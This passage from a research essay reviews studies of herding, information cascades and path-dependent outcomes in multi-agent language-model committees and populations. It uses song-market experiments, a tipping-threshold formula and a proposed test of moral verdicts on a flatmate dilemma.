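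| Model | Effect against fixed strategies compared with effect against a copy of itself |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 points larger against a copy |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 points larger against a copy |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 points larger against a copy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 points smaller against a copy |

For GPT-5.2, the new description changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against fixed strategies. When two copies played each other, cooperation fell by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Three of the four fixed strategies don't react to the other player: one always cooperates, one always defects and one moves at random. Any opponent that responds, not just a language model, might therefore produce the larger effect. Interaction can amplify the effect of a harmless change of wording, but the result for DeepSeek shows that it can also reduce it. A game with two moves also differs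 greatly from a discussion in which members give reasons.

### Shorter memories

If old arguments carry small differences forward, showing the agents fewer old arguments should help. In commercial committees with roles, Shimao and colleagues reduced the number of recent arguments in each prompt from 15 to three, and the growth rate fell in all four scenarios they tested. If the change had no effect, all four would fall by chance about one time in 16. In a stricter version, they included only the latest argument in each prompt, and the rate fell in both scenarios they tried. They don't report whether fewer decisions flipped, which a user of the committee would want to know.

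This remedy has a drawback that the growth rate doesn't measure. With five members and a memory of three arguments, each member no longer reads a full round, so a good point drops out of memory unless somebody repeats it. If the members speak in turn, the speaking order also determines whose arguments each member reads. The committee might therefore become less sensitive to the wording of the question but more sensitive to speaking order. Running the short-memory committee in several orders would test this.

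Forgetting can remove good reasons along with accidental differences. The independent vote is the extreme case, since no member reads anyone else's argument. A less drastic option would be to keep a list of distinct arguments, so that a point gains no weight merely because five agents have restated it.

### From policy choices to blame

Policy questions are more like moral questions than exam questions are, because facts alone don't determine the answer. In one of the 12 scenarios, the committee chooses between saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and holding a lottery for fairness, much the same choice that Zohny's ventilator panels faced. In scenarios like this, the committee results probably apply quite directly to moral discussion, at least with similar models and rules.

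The case is less certain for everyday blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits to a Reddit dilemma, such as changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of single models' verdicts. Verdicts already varied at about that rate between identical runs, so most of those flips may have been chance. Harmless edits therefore have little effect for a group to amplify, but the group could still amplify the chance variation.

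The length of the discussion matters too. The Reddit debates lasted at most four rounds and stopped as soon as the models agreed. If the growth rates for health insurance applied from the first round, a distance would grow over four rounds by 18% in a committee of copies with roles and by 33% in a mixed committee without roles. Both increases are much smaller than those over a 20-round discussion. The first-speaker effect in the Reddit debates works faster because a later speaker can adopt the first verdict immediately.

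The policy scenarios and the Reddit dilemmas both overrepresent close cases by design. The more a single model's verdicts on a dilemma vary between identical runs, the more easily its verdict tends to flip (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model). A few independent reruns before any discussion could therefore identify many of the dilemmas on which a group's verdict is likely to be fragile.

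Researchers could eventually compare policy decisions with costs, coverage or other outcomes, and Shimao and colleagues propose linking instability to decision quality as a next step. No such comparison could settle whether Mara is at fault. If two equivalent accounts of her conduct lead to opposite verdicts, the committee has given no reason to prefer either verdict.

The person who describes a personal dilemma often has a stake in the verdict. A deterministic committee is then easier to manipulate, because Mara could try 20 harmless wordings in private and submit one that clears her, knowing that the committee will repeat its verdict. Her flatmate could do the same with a wording that blames Mara. An organisation that runs such a committee could instead generate the wordings itself and report how many led to each verdict.

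## Populations of models that see earlier choices

Rerunning a five-member committee shows how much the outcomes of one small group can vary. Sociologists devised a larger version of this test twenty years ago. They randomly divide hundreds or thousands of people among parallel "worlds", show each person what earlier people in the same world chose, and compare the worlds' outcomes. Participants don't exchange arguments, so the effect of earlier choices is easier to isolate.

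### When ignoring your own judgment makes sense

Suppose the flatmate's plants died either of thirst or of a disease they already had, and the two causes are equally likely. Gardeners take turns inspecting the plants. Each inspection points to the right cause 70% of the time, and each gardener announces only a conclusion, which all later gardeners hear.

The first two inspections point to thirst, and both gardeners say so. The third gardener finds signs of disease. By Bayes' rule, her odds of thirst against disease are

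$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{0.7}{0.3},$$

so thirst is still 70% likely. If she wants to be right, she should say "thirst" despite her own inspection. But she would have said "thirst" whatever she found, so her answer tells the fourth gardener nothing, and he is in the same position as she was. From then on everyone says "thirst". This is an information cascade.

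Abhijit Banerjee introduced a model of this kind in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper that year. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for people to act on their private information. If that information is right with probability $q$, they act on it only while the belief they all share lies between $1-q$ and $q$.

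If the first two gardeners disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability $0.3^2/(0.3^2+0.7^2)$, or about 16%, and adding more gardeners doesn't help. If 101 gardeners voted separately, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

The gardeners have good reason to follow one another because each has inspected the plants separately. Copies of one model that read the same dilemma have no separate evidence, and their verdicts are random draws from the same probabilities. A copy therefore has much less reason to abandon its own view when another copy disagrees.

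### Songs and party lines

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), offered 14,341 people 48 unknown songs to play and download. In each of two experiments, some people chose without seeing what others had downloaded. The rest each entered one of eight worlds and saw how many times people in that world had already downloaded each song. The first experiment arranged the songs at random (weak influence), and the second listed them by popularity (strong influence).

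If $m_{ij}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in world $j$, the unpredictability of the outcome is

$$U=\frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{ij}-m_{ik}\right|,$$

the average difference in a song's share over all 28 pairs of worlds. As a baseline, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent world into two random halves and compared those.

Success was more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts, and both effects were larger when the influence was stronger. The songs that people liked most when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

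Macy, Deri and colleagues applied the design to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). In the first of their two experiments, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans in ten worlds responded to up to 20 statements. In eight of the worlds, the colour of a statement showed which party had agreed with it more so far. The party that agreed more varied between worlds for 13 of the 20 statements. For example, in one world most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it, while the reverse happened in four others.

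The party split among the first ten people to answer predicted the split among later participants much better (a correlation of 0.67) than the split in the independent worlds did (0.18). Some of the statements concerned values, such as obedience and group loyalty, so the experiment is fairly close to moral judgment. But Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, and they asked people to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican" to strengthen the influence. Early answers would presumably matter less on an issue like abortion.

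### Thirteen populations of models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the song experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know a song's reputation, and showed the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent was a fresh call to the model with a persona that included an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. The agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

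Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen worlds of 720 agents in which agents saw the number of earlier recommendations. Eight of those worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and the other eight by popularity (strong influence).

Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. This is a large difference given that the average share was only 2.1%. If all the models in each world had recommended the same song, and that song had been different in every world, the difference would have been 4.2 points. Models without a reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in the original experiments. Reasoning models were only modestly less predictable than people, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini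 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable under strong influence.

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far each world departed from independent judgment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ind}}},$$

where $p_i$ is a song's share in the world and $p_i^{\text{ind}}$ its share in the independent world. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

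These multiples may exaggerate the difference, because the models' independent choices were already much more concentrated on a few songs than people's were. $D$ rises sharply when a song that was rarely chosen independently becomes popular. With natural logarithms, a song with 5% of recommendations adds 0.05 to $D$ if its independent share was 2%, but 0.20 if that share was 0.1%. People also listened to music instead of reading lyrics and could try as many songs as they liked. Because of such differences, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark.

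The next table shows how strongly a song's success in an influence world correlated with its share in the independent world and with its share among the first 30 agents (or people) in that influence world. The first correlation measures success as the song's share in the whole influence world, and the second as its share among everyone who came after the first 30.

| Population | Independent share, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
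|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.765 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |

Later agents' choices could correlate highly with those of the first 30 even without influence, since copies of one model would choose many of the same songs anyway. This could explain most of GPT-5's result, but not the result for Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly even though it had little relation to what the model recommends independently.

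Cascades can correct themselves if later choosers rely enough on their own taste. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half and checked which half was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. Among models, the later half was sometimes closer and sometimes farther, and the average change was about zero under strong influence. Reasoning models herded less but didn't reliably correct an early error. Each world stopped after 720 agents, so a correction might still have occurred later.

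The Reddit debates left open whether reasoning before answering makes a model less likely to follow earlier speakers. The song results suggest that it might, but the reasoning models were also more capable, averaging 32 on a general index of ability, compared with 11 for the others. Models with higher scores tended to herd less, and 13 models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability. Reasoning also doesn't stop a model from considering popularity, which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in all its reasoning logs.

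The agents in this experiment judged songs rather than moral questions, and they saw counts of earlier choices without any arguments. A song's popularity could influence both which lyrics an agent chose to read and what it recommended. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the average difference between worlds under strong influence fell from 2.4 to 2.0 points. A model that judges Mara always reads the whole case, so earlier verdicts can affect only its judgment, and herding may be weaker.

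### The tipping threshold

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a formula from the physics of magnets to predict when a group will tip into a shared bias. Code one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let $m_t$ be the group's average in round $t$. Apart from random fluctuations, the next average is

$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda z\,m_t+h}{T}\right).$$

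Here $\lambda$ is the pull of one other agent's answer, $z$ is the number of other agents that each agent sees, $h$ is each agent's own leaning, and $T$ is the noise, which Okawa identifies with the sampling temperature. A weak leaning produces only a modest majority when $\lambda z/T$ is below 1, but can produce near-unanimity when it is above 1. In small groups the change is gradual.

If $h/T=0.1$, an agent on its own gives the favoured answer 55% of the time. The group settles at about 60% when $\lambda z/T=0.5$ and at 98% when $\lambda z/T=2$, but in the second case the formula also has another stable outcome, in which 97% give the other answer. In about a quarter of groups of ten, four or fewer members would start with the favoured answer, and by the formula those groups move to the other one. Past the threshold, groups can therefore shift systematically towards their members' leaning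 and still be path-dependent, with the outcome depending on chance in the first round. Okawa mostly reports the size of the final majority without its direction, so the results don't show how often identical groups ended on opposite sides.

Okawa tested the prediction on 11 models with two simple tasks: choosing between the letters O and I, and deciding whether Jane or John should do a job. The agents saw only one another's answers. Okawa varied the temperature and nudged the models towards one answer. At low temperatures, even a weak leaning grew until nearly all the agents gave the same answer, usually within a few rounds, while high temperatures mostly prevented this.

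This pattern fits the theory, but low temperature makes agents agree even if they never interact. A model that gives an answer 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 gives it about 88% of the time at 0.1, because lowering the temperature makes the likelier option even more likely. When Okawa fitted the formula to the debates about Jane and John, the GPT models' conformity was negative, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still approached unanimity on that task at low temperatures. For that model, low noise may explain more of the agreement than conformity does.

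Better evidence that interaction has an effect comes from two more realistic tasks. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built investment portfolios. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared replies written by those two models. At low temperatures, the agents' preference for American stocks or for their own model's replies grew within one or two rounds after they first answered separately. Temperature alone can't explain this growth, because it stayed the same throughout each debate.

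Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached a weaker consensus than groups of copies of one model, as Okawa had predicted from the copies' behaviour. But mixed-model policy committees without roles drifted further apart than committees of copies, so a weaker consensus doesn't guarantee a more repeatable verdict. Okawa also proposes raising the temperature as a remedy, which may weaken a shared bias but also makes each member's verdict on moral questions more random.

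### Conventions, minorities and prediction

Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of interacting models developed common conventions and collective biases without anyone choosing them. Committed minorities, which kept to one answer whatever the others did, changed the norm for the whole population. A moral discussion could contain such a minority by accident if some of its members have as much inertia as GPT-4.1 had in the Reddit debates.

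In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) show that testing a single agent can be enough to predict a cascade. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They first measured how often one agent shared each post for different numbers of contacts, querying it 200 times for each combination of post and number of contacts. A mathematical theory based on these measurements predicted how far the posts spread in the simulations and how many initial sharers each post needed to reach half the network.

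The prediction worked only if the measurements included the total number of contacts. When two of ten contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, even though the fraction was the same. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, Mistral 7B, and the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. A similar table of responses for Mara's case could show how many earlier verdicts against her it takes to sway a model. The table would be much harder to compile if the prompt also contained arguments, because they can vary without limit.

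### Adding reasons and moral questions

In the gardeners' case, exchanging reasons would prevent the cascade. The third gardener finds signs of disease but announces only her conclusion, so the fourth never learns of them. If all the gardeners described what they had found, everyone could weigh the full evidence, and an early mistake would soon lose its influence.

This requires each speaker to report its own evidence. In the Reddit debates, the models gave a verdict first and then wrote an explanation to fit it. If a third model blames Mara only because two others did, and writes a new argument against her, the fourth model reads three arguments where the third read two. Such arguments would strengthen the cascade. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by having every agent write down its considerations before it sees any verdicts, then showing later agents those notes, the earlier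 verdicts, or both.

None of the experiments above ran parallel worlds of models on moral questions. The policy committees come closest, since they exchanged arguments and one of their scenarios concerned whose lives to save. But each committee had only five members, who spoke repeatedly. For a more direct test, 100 agents could judge Mara in turn in each of eight worlds, and another 100 could judge her separately. This would take 900 short calls per dilemma. Researchers could then report how many of the 28 pairs of worlds ended with opposite majorities.

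If moral verdicts behave like the songs in the human experiment, a verdict that nearly every agent gives independently should win in almost every world. Early movers would then change the outcome mainly on dilemmas that divide agents answering independently. Repeating the test on many dilemmas would show how divided the agents have to be for early movers to have this effect.
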